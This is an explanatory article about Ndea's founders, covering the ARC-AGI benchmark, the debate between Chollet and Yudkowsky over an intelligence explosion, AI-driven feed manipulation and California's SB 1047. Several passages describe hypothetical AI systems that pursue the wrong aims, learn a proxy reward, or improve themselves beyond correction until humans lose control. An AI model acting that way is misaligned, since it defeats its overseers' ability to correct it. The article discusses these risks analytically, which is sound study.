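# François Chollet and Mike Knoop of Ndea on AI risk, regulation and the safety of AGI

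## Who the founders are and what Ndea is trying to build

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, founded Ndea. The small research lab aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as general as a human. Both men dispute some warnings about this kind of system. Chollet has argued, notably in a 2017 essay, that AI will not set off a runaway "intelligence explosion". Knoop, whose public record is much shorter, has called the best-known story of AI catastrophe "mythical".

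### From Keras and Zapier to Ndea

In 2015, Chollet released Keras, a programming library that lets developers assemble neural networks from ready-made parts. It had more than two million users by November 2024, when Jia and Amatriain (2024) announced in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!* that he was leaving Google. In 2019, while at Google, he published the puzzle benchmark now called ARC-AGI, along with a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of little help.

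Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software connects business applications so that people who cannot program can automate their work. In January 2022 he read a paper on "chain of thought", which means having a large language model (LLM, a neural network that learns to predict text) reason step by step. It surprised him, because he thought he had already allowed for everything such models could do. He gave up his executive role running product engineering and went back to being an ordinary researcher at Zapier. As he said in *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode from mid-2024, he wanted to know whether AI was on the path to AGI, and he decided that it was not. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles persuaded him, because AI scores on them were still low and the gains were getting smaller, while scores on other tests were approaching human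 ones at a growing pace.

Knoop spent nights and weekends on his own ideas for beating the benchmark, then flew to meet Chollet in early 2024 and asked him why so few researchers had heard of it. In Knoop's informal survey, only one or two in ten had. Chollet answered that researchers flock to tests on which somebody has already made progress. To draw attention to the benchmark, they launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, with a pool of over a million dollars. The grand prize was for scoring 85% on puzzles that the organisers kept private. Entries had to run within twelve hours on one modest graphics chip, without internet access, and winners had to publish their methods. In Patel's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, the podcast interview that announced the contest, Chollet said, "The goal is to accelerate progress towards AGI." Over 1,400 teams entered that year and nobody won the grand prize,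 according to ARC Prize (2025). The two founders paid for everything themselves until January 2025, when they turned the contest into a non-profit foundation.

They announced Ndea in the same month. SiliconANGLE's *François Chollet reveals he’s leading a new startup* (2025) reported that Knoop stepped down as Zapier's head of AI but kept his seat on its board. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quoted a statement in which Chollet spoke of "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving.

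Ndea has a small team of 15, was founded in 2024 and is in the start-up accelerator Y Combinator's Winter 2026 batch, according to *Ndea*, its company profile on the accelerator's site. It is unclear how much money Ndea has. SiliconANGLE could not tell at the launch whether it had raised any, and the Y Combinator profile gives no figure.

### The technical bet

Ndea plans to combine deep learning with program synthesis. Chollet had the idea long before the company existed. In his July 2017 essay *The Future of Deep Learning*, he predicted a blend of "formal algorithmic modules" for reasoning and "geometric modules" for intuition. His fullest spoken explanation is in the interview with Patel.

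Deep learning starts from a large adjustable function, which Chollet calls a curve. Training compares the function's output with the right answer, nudges each adjustable number in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many times. This procedure, gradient descent, uses computing power efficiently because every error gives information about where a better solution lies. But it uses data inefficiently. The curve can interpolate between its training examples but is unconstrained far from them, so the examples have to densely cover the range of inputs it has to handle.

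Program synthesis looks for a short program instead. The designer supplies a small language of basic operations, and the computer combines them until it finds a program that reproduces the examples. One or two examples may be enough, and a correct program works on inputs that look nothing like them. Knoop and Chollet (2024) illustrate the difference with addition in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. Somebody who has memorised many sums can guess the answer to a similar one, while somebody who knows the procedure can add any two numbers exactly. The trouble is that the number of possible combinations multiplies with every extra step.

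This made-up puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI uses three-by-three grids, written row by row, with 0 for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 / 110 / 000 | 000 / 002 / 022 |
| Second example | 110 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 022 |
| Test | 010 / 110 / 000 | ? |

The rule is to mirror the shape left to right, paint it red and drop it to the floor, which makes the answer 000 / 020 / 022. Turning the shape a quarter-turn anticlockwise, painting it red and sliding it to the right also fits the first example, but it fails on the second because it leaves the bar upright.

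Chollet told Patel that people who attack ARC-AGI this way use languages of 100 to 200 operations. With 150 operations, there are 150 programs of one step, 22,500 of two and 3,375,000 of three. A computer can search all 3,397,650 of them. Six are the right rule, because its three steps can go in any order. The number of programs rises to about 76 billion at five steps and nearly 6 followed by 21 zeros at ten.

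A neural network trained on many such puzzles can estimate from the examples that a colour change, a reflection and some downward movement are likely, and that most other operations are not. If the search keeps only the five most likely operations at each step, it has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 candidates to check, about 22,000 times fewer than before. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with program length, but there are now roughly ten million ten-step programs, which is feasible to search. However, the network can be wrong. If its five operations include the needed one 90% of the time at each step, and its misses are independent, the search keeps the correct three-step program 73% of the time and the correct ten-step program only 35% of the time.

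Chollet described this arrangement to Patel as program search with deep learning inside it to propose the next step and judge whether a half-built program is worth continuing. Neural networks would also hold general knowledge and supply some of the building blocks. In the talk with Knoop, he compared this to using a map of the Paris metro. The metro is a set of separate stops and links, and finding a route by trying every path would take a long time. A map shows the distances and directions between stations, so a glance at it rules out most of the paths.

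In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, used the LLM GPT-4o to guide a program search. It wrote 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, and he ran them all against the examples. He scored 43%, the top result on a secondary leaderboard that the ARC Prize ran outside the official contest so that people could try online models. Knoop estimated that the same method would need over 100 million programs per puzzle to beat the benchmark, because each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of programs. That suggests the search needs better guidance, though the LLM was already guiding it a good deal. Microsoft's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search*, an early test of a network steering a conventional program search, reported a 67% speed-up with no loss of accuracy, and up to a twelvefold speed-up on some tasks. Those gains are useful but far smaller than the factor of 22,000, which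 comes from a toy example with a network that guides the search well.

More recent evidence also supports this view but doesn't settle the question. In 2026, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* described a puzzle solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural solver, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger say is better than either solver alone. But they ran two finished solvers side by side, while Ndea wants to build a single system in which the network guides the search, which is harder.

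Besides guidance, changing how a problem is represented can keep the number of possibilities manageable, and it can decide whether the problem is solvable at all. In an episode of *Abstract Synthesis*, Ndea's podcast about research papers in the field, company researcher Céline Hocquette discusses a method that first breaks the examples into simple relational facts.

This bet is closer to the large laboratories' strategy than it may sound. Chollet told Patel that LLM methods and program search sit at two ends of one spectrum. He said an LLM combines millions of building blocks shallowly, while a classic program search combines a couple of hundred deeply, and he expected the best results somewhere in between. At Ndea's launch he said that every frontier laboratory was already exploring program synthesis. According to The Decoder, Ndea differs in giving the two techniques equal importance,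 while most laboratories see program synthesis as one small piece. Patel put to him the opposing view that reasoning is fairly easy to add once a large model has learned enough, for instance by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in a right answer. Chollet thought reasoning was the hard part, and he called the disagreement an empirical question. His examples of things LLMs could not do date from 2024 and don't show what the models of 2026 can do.

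### Three doubts that are easy to confuse

Readers need four terms to understand the founders' views on risk. An *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesis that AI able to design better AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate and soon far exceed humans. This would happen through *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system's improvements help it make further ones. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. The classic worry is that a badly aligned system would improve itself so fast that nobody could correct it, and humanity would permanently lose control.

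Chollet is well known for doubting that LLMs will lead to AGI, but that doubt is compatible with expecting AGI soon by another route. Ndea would make little sense if its founders did not think another route might work. Chollet told Patel, "If you keep scaling up deep learning, this will not lead to AGI", and in the same answer he said that scaling would continue to bring benefits.

Someone can doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still think LLMs will become AGI, as long as they expect progress after that to be gradual. Doubting either doesn't show that AI is safe. Software far short of AGI can help a government or company manipulate people. An AGI that improves slowly may still have the wrong aims, and the slowness helps only if somebody notices in time and can act. Someone could also believe in an intelligence explosion and expect it to turn out well.

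Chollet's list of his writings includes *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published in November 2017, and *What Worries Me About AI*, published four months later. On his website, he sums up the second as a plea not to use AI to manipulate users.

The opinions are related. If LLMs are a dead end, there may be more time to prepare, and if there is no intelligence explosion, there should be more warning. Knoop made a similar argument to Sequoia Capital's hosts, saying he expected AGI to arrive as a "stair step" of technology, which would give society many chances to examine what the systems can do and decide how to deploy them. For that pace to make AGI safer, people would have to find dangerous abilities by inspecting the systems before those abilities do serious harm.

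### What the founders' record consists of

Chollet's essays deserve the most weight as evidence of his views because he chose the words, gave his reasons at length and still lists the essays under his name. *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, from 2012, is the oldest on this subject. The essays are dated, however, and one from 2017 is evidence only of what he believed in 2017. Knoop's main statements are interviews and talks.

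Interviews are a good source for a person's reasons, especially when the interviewer pushes back as Patel did, but a poor source for exact wording. Chollet told Patel in passing that OpenAI "basically set back progress towards AGI" by perhaps five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still featuring the remark more than two years later, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet's reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that LLMs had drawn people and money away from everything else, but he did not base the number on a calculation. He was complaining as someone who wants AGI sooner, not warning about safety.

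Short posts are reliable for dates and announcements but rarely have room for an argument. Neowin's *Google loses yet another AI pioneer as Keras creator leaves* reproduced one such announcement, in which Chollet said he was leaving Google to start a company "with a friend".

Finally, company text represents the organisation and is aimed at recruits and backers, so it is poor evidence of what either founder believes individually. Even a statement that both men signed can be narrower than it looks. In January 2025 they wrote that ARC Prize was "not trying to measure AI risk" with superhuman exam questions, which describes the purpose of a benchmark without estimating how large the risk is.

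## 2017 to 2019: Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

### Good's argument and the two titles

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good thought the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not followed the idea to its conclusion, since such a machine would not remain anyone's tool.

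Good did not establish how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. Infinitely many generations fit into a finite period if each brings the same improvement in half the time. But if each generation brings half the improvement of the one before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first.

Chollet's essay of November 2017 circulated under two titles. Its critics quoted it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet's own list of writings has "implausibility", which fits the argument better because he offered no proof. He argued against the idea that a "seed AI", a system slightly better than people at solving problems in general, would set off an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered on 6 December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published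 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line and tried only to show that its arguments fail, leaving the full case for an explosion to his other writings.

### Can intelligence be general?

Chollet began by denying that "general" intelligence exists. He cited the no free lunch theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He wrote that octopus intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and human intelligence in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain inside an octopus would learn to use its eight limbs, or survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head.

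The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of the theorem, which he considered trivial. Yudkowsky used coin flips to explain the problem. Almost all possible sequences of heads and tails have no pattern. If every sequence is equally likely, the next flip is still 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row, and no method of prediction is better than any other. But the real universe is orderly, so some methods work in far more situations than others.

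His example was Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. A fixed guess of 73% is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and can spot a repeating cycle of heads-tails-tails and predict each flip, while Laplace's rule converges to a one-third probability of heads.

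As for the octopus, Yudkowsky pointed out that people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it. People at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot. If an AI needed three days' practice to control a new body, that would hardly slow it down.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. The theorem averages over all possible problems, but the real world does not present them all equally. An intelligence can also be specialised in some sense and still be far broader than a human one.

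### Genius, culture and Go

Chollet also argued that a mind's surroundings limit what it can do. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of perhaps fewer than 5,000 words. He therefore compared improving the brain alone to speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. As evidence, he pointed to people with exceptionally high IQs, who mostly don't solve famous problems or take over the world. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person.

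Yudkowsky thought this evidence covered too narrow a range, since Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. By the same reasoning, he argued, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that no human could reach the Moon. He also did not think that children raised in isolation reveal much about machines. Human children have nearly always grown up among people, so natural selection did not favor a brain that develops without them, but an engineer might build one.

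AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days it surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters. So in Go, at least, the best human play does not indicate the limits of a machine.

Chollet did not accept such results as evidence of general ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he observed that a computer can generate unlimited practice for any video game, and that with that much practice even a crude system that looks up the nearest stored example can master a task. To his knowledge, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. He also cited OpenAI Five, which beat top professionals at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within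 days of its public release, however, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

That is a fair reply about generality, but it doesn't fix the argument based on human genius. It is harder to say whether AI research resembles Go. An AI can write and test small programs very quickly, but training a large model takes time and expensive equipment however clever the designer is.

### One brain or a whole civilisation

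The essay's most distinctive argument is that if people ever build superhuman AI, civilisation as a whole will have designed it. No individual human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, Chollet wrote, and the work would draw on centuries of accumulated books, mathematics, science and computers. Future AIs would contribute to the same collective effort, but a single AI could not design a greater one, "no more than any of us can."

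Yudkowsky replied that single agents sometimes outperform the collective work of many people, as the chess and Go programs had, and that Chollet needed to explain why designing AI should be different. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under four chess masters. He suggested that human brains combine badly because speech connects them so slowly, and that an AI might have a much faster link to its tools and colleagues.

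The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, but added that simulating average people in larger numbers and at higher speed would accelerate scientific discovery.

Copying is a more serious difficulty for Chollet than the chess game, because a company with one capable AI can run many copies of it, divide the work among them and let them share results. If it takes a civilisation to design a better intelligence, a large population of AIs might serve as one. Chollet's argument counts much less against many AIs working together than against a single isolated one.

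### Does progress stay linear?

Even if a population of AIs could do the work, Chollet expected it to run into bottlenecks. He saw self-improving systems as already common: robots help to build better robots, conquests fund further conquests, and money makes more money. He argued that some other part of such a system always starts to hold it back, which prevents an explosion. He thought science was the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, since its discoveries yield better instruments and computers. Yet he judged that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers have to study for longer and specialise more narrowly. He concluded that progress in problem-solving is roughly linear and would stay so.

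Chollet had tried to model this five years earlier in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He gave an imaginary scientific field 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, both from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and pick the discoveries that bring them the most impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher averaged 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He inferred that science gets exponentially harder. He then imagined an AI whose discoveries lose value exponentially while its research speeds up in proportion to what it already knows. Its total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so the speed-up levels off and progress fades towards zero. The AI could make linear progress if its resources grew exponentially.

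However, discovery in the simulation gets harder more gradually than Chollet's "exponentially" implies. On his assumptions, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort until about two thirds of the available impact has been used up. This rule gives 816, 338 and 259 points for the first three researchers, close to what he found. If his self-improving AI faced the same decline in returns, it would progress linearly on fixed resources while the rule held. Chollet admitted that he had no data and asked readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog", so it is weak evidence either way.

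Yudkowsky thought the general claim about linear progress was "refuted by a single glance at world GDP", which has grown exponentially. Investment, Chollet's own example, also grows exponentially when the returns are reinvested. But Yudkowsky largely agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every newborn human to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can be copied. Barak disagreed with Chollet outright and held that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science.

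GDP is a counterexample to the claim that no complex system grows exponentially, but steady economic growth isn't an explosion. An economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double each time, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the doubling time to shrink.

The two men also disagreed about what holds AI research back. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think 1,000 times faster but cannot run new physical experiments any faster, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. Neither man had measured how much research time thinking takes, but Yudkowsky's guess requires it to be about 98% if thinking and other work happen in turn. If thinking took half the time, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace.

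Finally, Yudkowsky objected that a limit on machine intelligence protects people only if it is low enough. His example was a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot, but which nobody survives. Chollet's 2012 model is open to the same objection, because he allowed that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained.

### A worked illustration of the growth question

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had already identified the key quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover gains that explode, gains that only multiply the speed of progress, and gains that soon taper off.

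A simple equation covers the range. It is an illustration and does not come from Chollet or his critics. Let I be an AI's capability and let it change over time according to

dI/dt = e^((a − k)I)

Here a is how fast capability raises research output, and k is how fast the remaining problems get harder. If I starts at 0 and a differs from k, the solution is I = −ln(1 − (a − k)t)/(a − k). If a equals k, the solution is I = t.

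| Time | Difficulty grows faster (a − k = −0.1) | Equal (a = k) | Output grows faster (a − k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10.0 | Diverges |

Capability grows logarithmically in the first case, grows linearly in the second, and becomes infinite in finite time in the third. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the equation stops applying once some physical limit takes over. But at time 1 each case differs from the next by only about 5%, so a short record of early progress would be little help in telling which one holds.

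If resources grow in proportion to e^(0.1t), the case where difficulty grows faster also gives I = t. A straight line can therefore mean either that output and difficulty are in balance or that society is adding ever more money and people to make up for rising difficulty. Chollet thought the second was true of science. If he was right, and the same relation holds for AI research, an AI working with fixed resources would slow down.

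It may not hold for AI research. Over the past century scientists improved their tools, but each new generation had much the same brains as the last and needed decades of education. An AI that improves the researcher as well as the tools, and copies the result immediately, could have a higher value of *a* than human science ever had. Chollet would expect this to make little difference, because he didn't think brains were the constraint. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about that, and the history of science can't settle it.

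Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale. Exponential growth in GDP is linear growth in its logarithm, so calling progress "linear" means little without saying what is being measured. Taking the logarithm does not remove runaway growth, though, because if a quantity diverges at time 10, so does its logarithm.

### What Chollet told Lex Fridman

Chollet repeated the case in 2019 on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* episode *François Chollet*, but made more modest claims about its strength. He said it was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he wanted to question a dominant story. He accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can go faster. He also thought explosive growth was probably possible "to some extent" within a specific field.

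His main objection was still that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together, so improving the brain alone makes little sense. He said that many people are probably as gifted as Einstein but never meet the right problem at the right time, and the podcast also released this part under a title based on that remark, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*.

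Chollet compared self-improvement to a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. Air resistance would limit its speed, and without air, something else would. In his words, "exponential progress triggers exponential friction." In science, the friction comes from having to coordinate more people, learn more before contributing, and buy more expensive equipment because researchers have already done the cheap experiments.

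By then he also had some evidence from a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, which drew on experts' ratings of major discoveries. Chollet described the result as a flat line across physics, biology and medicine, despite exponential growth in the number of scientists. This is good evidence that discoveries become harder to make, though expert opinion is a rough measure of progress and the article covered only human scientists.

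Another of his explanations weakens his forecast. He suggested that scientific progress stays linear because people expect it to, and society adjusts its investment accordingly. On this account, when funding falls and discoveries slow, easier ones become available and somebody steps in to make them. If so, the rate of progress depends on how much people choose to spend as well as on how hard the problems are, and a company or government that wanted faster progress could spend more.

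Chollet attributed much of the hostility he had met to people for whom the coming "singularity" is a belief system and part of their identity. That may describe some of his critics, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's arguments about the comparison with chimpanzees or the speed of researchers' brains. Barak shared much of Chollet's scepticism. He did not believe in a coming singularity, and he thought talk of AI as a new species was no more helpful than treating the weather as a god. Yet he still saw "a nontrivial chance" of creating a technology that eventually destroys humanity, and he wanted research on verifying that computer systems stay within set limits.

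### The 2019 definition of intelligence

Later that year Chollet gave the concept a precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. Skill alone was a poor measure, he argued, because developers can "buy" it with enough training data or hand-written rules. Leaving aside the probabilities of different courses of training, the contribution of one task is

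value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in a chosen range, which he called its scope. Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. The other quantities rest on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Priors are the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found even with the initial system and the simplest program that handled the training examples.

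For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.1 units of experience and the other 0.7. The first scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.67, so the first is three times as intelligent on this task. In practice nobody can calculate such scores, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet intended the formula as a guide to designing tests such as ARC-AGI, and he did not claim it was the one true definition.

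Others have questioned how much Chollet's definition of intelligence captures. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes the definition, while another doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on the definition may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which supports Chollet's complaint about looking at scores alone. But those figures measure cost, not the information his formula counts, so they don't test the definition directly.

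The paper is partly consistent with Chollet's 2017 claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since he still denied that any mind is universal. He compared human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but cannot survive on Venus, and people are likewise bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads or finding their way in four dimensions. But he used "general" for abilities that extend across the range of human tasks, and treated generality as a matter of degree.

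That brought him closer to Yudkowsky. He now noted that the no free lunch theorem assumes every problem is equally likely, which isn't true of the problems that matter in this universe. He also saw no reason to think human learning efficiency is the maximum, and wrote that machines with greater efficiency or a wider scope would be more intelligent than humans. With these changes, the 2017 essay's opening argument against an explosion no longer holds, at least as he first put it. His argument about bottlenecks still holds because it never depended on the theorem. Even so, a machine that learned more efficiently than people would need less training before it could contribute to research, which would ease one kind of friction he had described to Fridman. Its research would still require slow experiments and expensive equipment.

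## 2018 to 2024: the dangers the founders named and their views on regulation

### Steering people through their feeds

In his essay *What Worries Me About AI*, dated 28 March 2018, Chollet warned that AI could be used to manipulate people. He wanted developers to give people AI "as a tool to gain greater agency over their circumstances" instead, according to his website. He had already written in 2010 that the logic of social networks conditions how people use the internet, and in 2016 that nobody could assume a technological revolution would be good for humanity.

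He explained how the manipulation could work in his 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. People get more and more of their information from online feeds, so a company that runs one both learns about its users and chooses what they see. It can then repeat four steps:

1. Record what a person reads, clicks on and posts, and use this to estimate their state of mind.
2. Predict how they would react to each item the feed could show next.
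3. Show the item most likely to move them in the desired direction.
4. Measure the response, update the estimate and start again.

A company can do this continuously and to whole populations. Chollet thought that existing AI was already good enough for it and that the result could be "mass manipulation of behavior and mass psychological control".

Whoever controls a feed can also influence users, without writing anything false or deleting anything, by choosing who sees their posts. To strengthen a user's political belief, the controller shows the user's posts about it to people who agree, and their likes reinforce it. To weaken the belief, the controller shows the posts to opponents, who attack the user. The user then hesitates to repeat the opinion and may eventually give it up.

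The strength of this influence depends on whether small effects accumulate. Suppose somebody starts out equally likely to post for or against a policy, and each round of likes and attacks raises the odds of a favourable post by 5%. After 50 rounds the odds are about 11 to 1, so 92% of new posts are favourable. But if a tenth of the accumulated effect, measured on the logarithm of the odds, wears off between rounds, the share never rises above 62%. These numbers are invented, and Chollet gave Fridman no measurements, so the interview is better evidence of what a platform could attempt than of how well it would work.

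Chollet thought feeds could do harm even when nobody intended it. He said their algorithms in 2019 had no explicit political goal and mostly maximised engagement, meaning clicks and other reactions. Fake news gets more clicks than real news because its authors can make it as surprising as they like. He also feared that a totalitarian government might take over the platforms and give the algorithms a political goal.

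### Letting users choose the goal

Chollet wanted to fix this by letting users decide what the algorithm optimises. He did not want companies to steer people towards better opinions, which he called "a very totalitarian mindset". Someone might ask YouTube to maximise how much they learn about a subject, taking accuracy into account, instead of how much they click. They would state their goal rather than adjust a panel of technical settings, and they could switch to a different algorithm if they felt manipulated. He thought that rating individual recommendations, as Spotify's listeners can, was not enough because the company still decides what to use the ratings for.

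Fridman objected that somebody still has to decide what counts as learning. He had learned a lot from a documentary about the flat Earth theory, but other viewers might not. Chollet replied that this was mostly a problem of interface design.

Theproposal is harder to carry out than that answer implies. A company can count clicks, but it cannot observe learning directly, so it would need a substitute such as quiz scores or hours of lectures watched. The algorithm could then raise the substitute without teaching anybody much. Chollet said that his proposal was not very realistic and would probably never happen. A company that sells advertising has a reason to prefer engagement, and a government that controls the platform could ignore user settings. Chollet still lists "steerable recommendation engines" among his interests on his website, which now introduces him as a co-founder of Ndea.

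### Is manipulation an alignment problem?

Whether a feed's algorithm is misaligned depends on whose aims it is supposed to serve. If the designers wanted to offer a useful service and chose engagement as a rough measure of usefulness, an algorithm that spreads outrage is misaligned with their aim. If they only wanted engagement, the algorithm does what they intend but fails its users. A feed that spreads propaganda for a government may be perfectly aligned with that government, and better alignment would make the abuse more effective.

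Fridman asked Chollet how hard it would be to build human morals into neural networks. Chollet answered that this was "really all about objective function engineering". An objective function is the quantity that a model is trained to maximise or minimise. He said that developers were using naive ones because the rest of the work was the hard part. He expected people to concentrate on specifying the goal as software automated the rest of the job, and "loss function engineer" to become a job title.

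This is a sensible account of how to specify a goal, but alignment also requires the trained system to pursue it. If every accurate article in the training data has a long list of references, a system rewarded for recommending accurate articles may learn to recommend any article with a long list, including inaccurate ones. User-chosen goals have a further weakness, because a feed that shapes people's opinions can also shape the goals they choose.

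### What Chollet said about extinction

Fridman also asked about long-term existential threats. Chollet repeated his concern about companies and governments controlling the algorithms, then asked whether Fridman meant the story of robots taking over. Fridman said it didn't need to involve a singularity, and that people might lose control of algorithms and hurt themselves, much as they could in a nuclear war. Chollet agreed that there were "concerning trends" but declined to make long-term predictions, because he didn't think anyone could foresee the dangers of AI in 50 or 100 years. So in 2019 he left open whether some future AI could cause human extinction.

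The question drew much more attention in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 30 May, over 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

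The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, published while Chollet was still at Google, reported his scathing comments on predictions of doom. He had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped saving because they expected AGI to bring abundance by then. He called both groups eschatological (end-of-the-world) cults that drive ordinary people to irrational beliefs and behaviour. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar complaint and added that a small number of well-funded radicals had great influence over regulators.

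According to The Decoder, Chollet thought that a takeover by Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, was not worth worrying about, and that current AI lacked intelligence and generality. The article also reports his view that people would still need a pension even if more general AI appeared in the coming years. His dismissal therefore extended to systems that did not exist yet, but it covered only the next few years and doesn't rule out danger from every possible future AI. The article paraphrases these remarks, so they can't support fine distinctions about what he meant.

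The point about pensions is good advice, but it is compatible with a high risk of extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within 20 years at 10% still has a 90% chance of living in a world where savings are useful, and would also have good reason to want governments to reduce the 10%. The anxiety these predictions cause is a reason to discuss the risk carefully, but it is not evidence about how large the risk is.

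### SB 1047, and whether to regulate uses or models

In 2019 Chollet told Fridman that the best anyone could do for the moment was raise awareness. He was encouraged that large companies and members of Congress had begun to talk about bias in algorithms, which very few people had discussed two or three years earlier. He also complained that society was handing decisions to algorithms with very little supervision. He did not propose a law in that discussion.

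The main American fight over AI regulation in 2024 was about California's SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill would have required developers of powerful AI models, and the companies that supplied the computing power to train them, to take precautions against critical harms, and its March 2024 version would also have created a state body to oversee them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that the requirements applied only to models trained with over $100 million of computing power, and that one danger the bill addressed was the loss of control over autonomous AI, possibly ending in human extinction.

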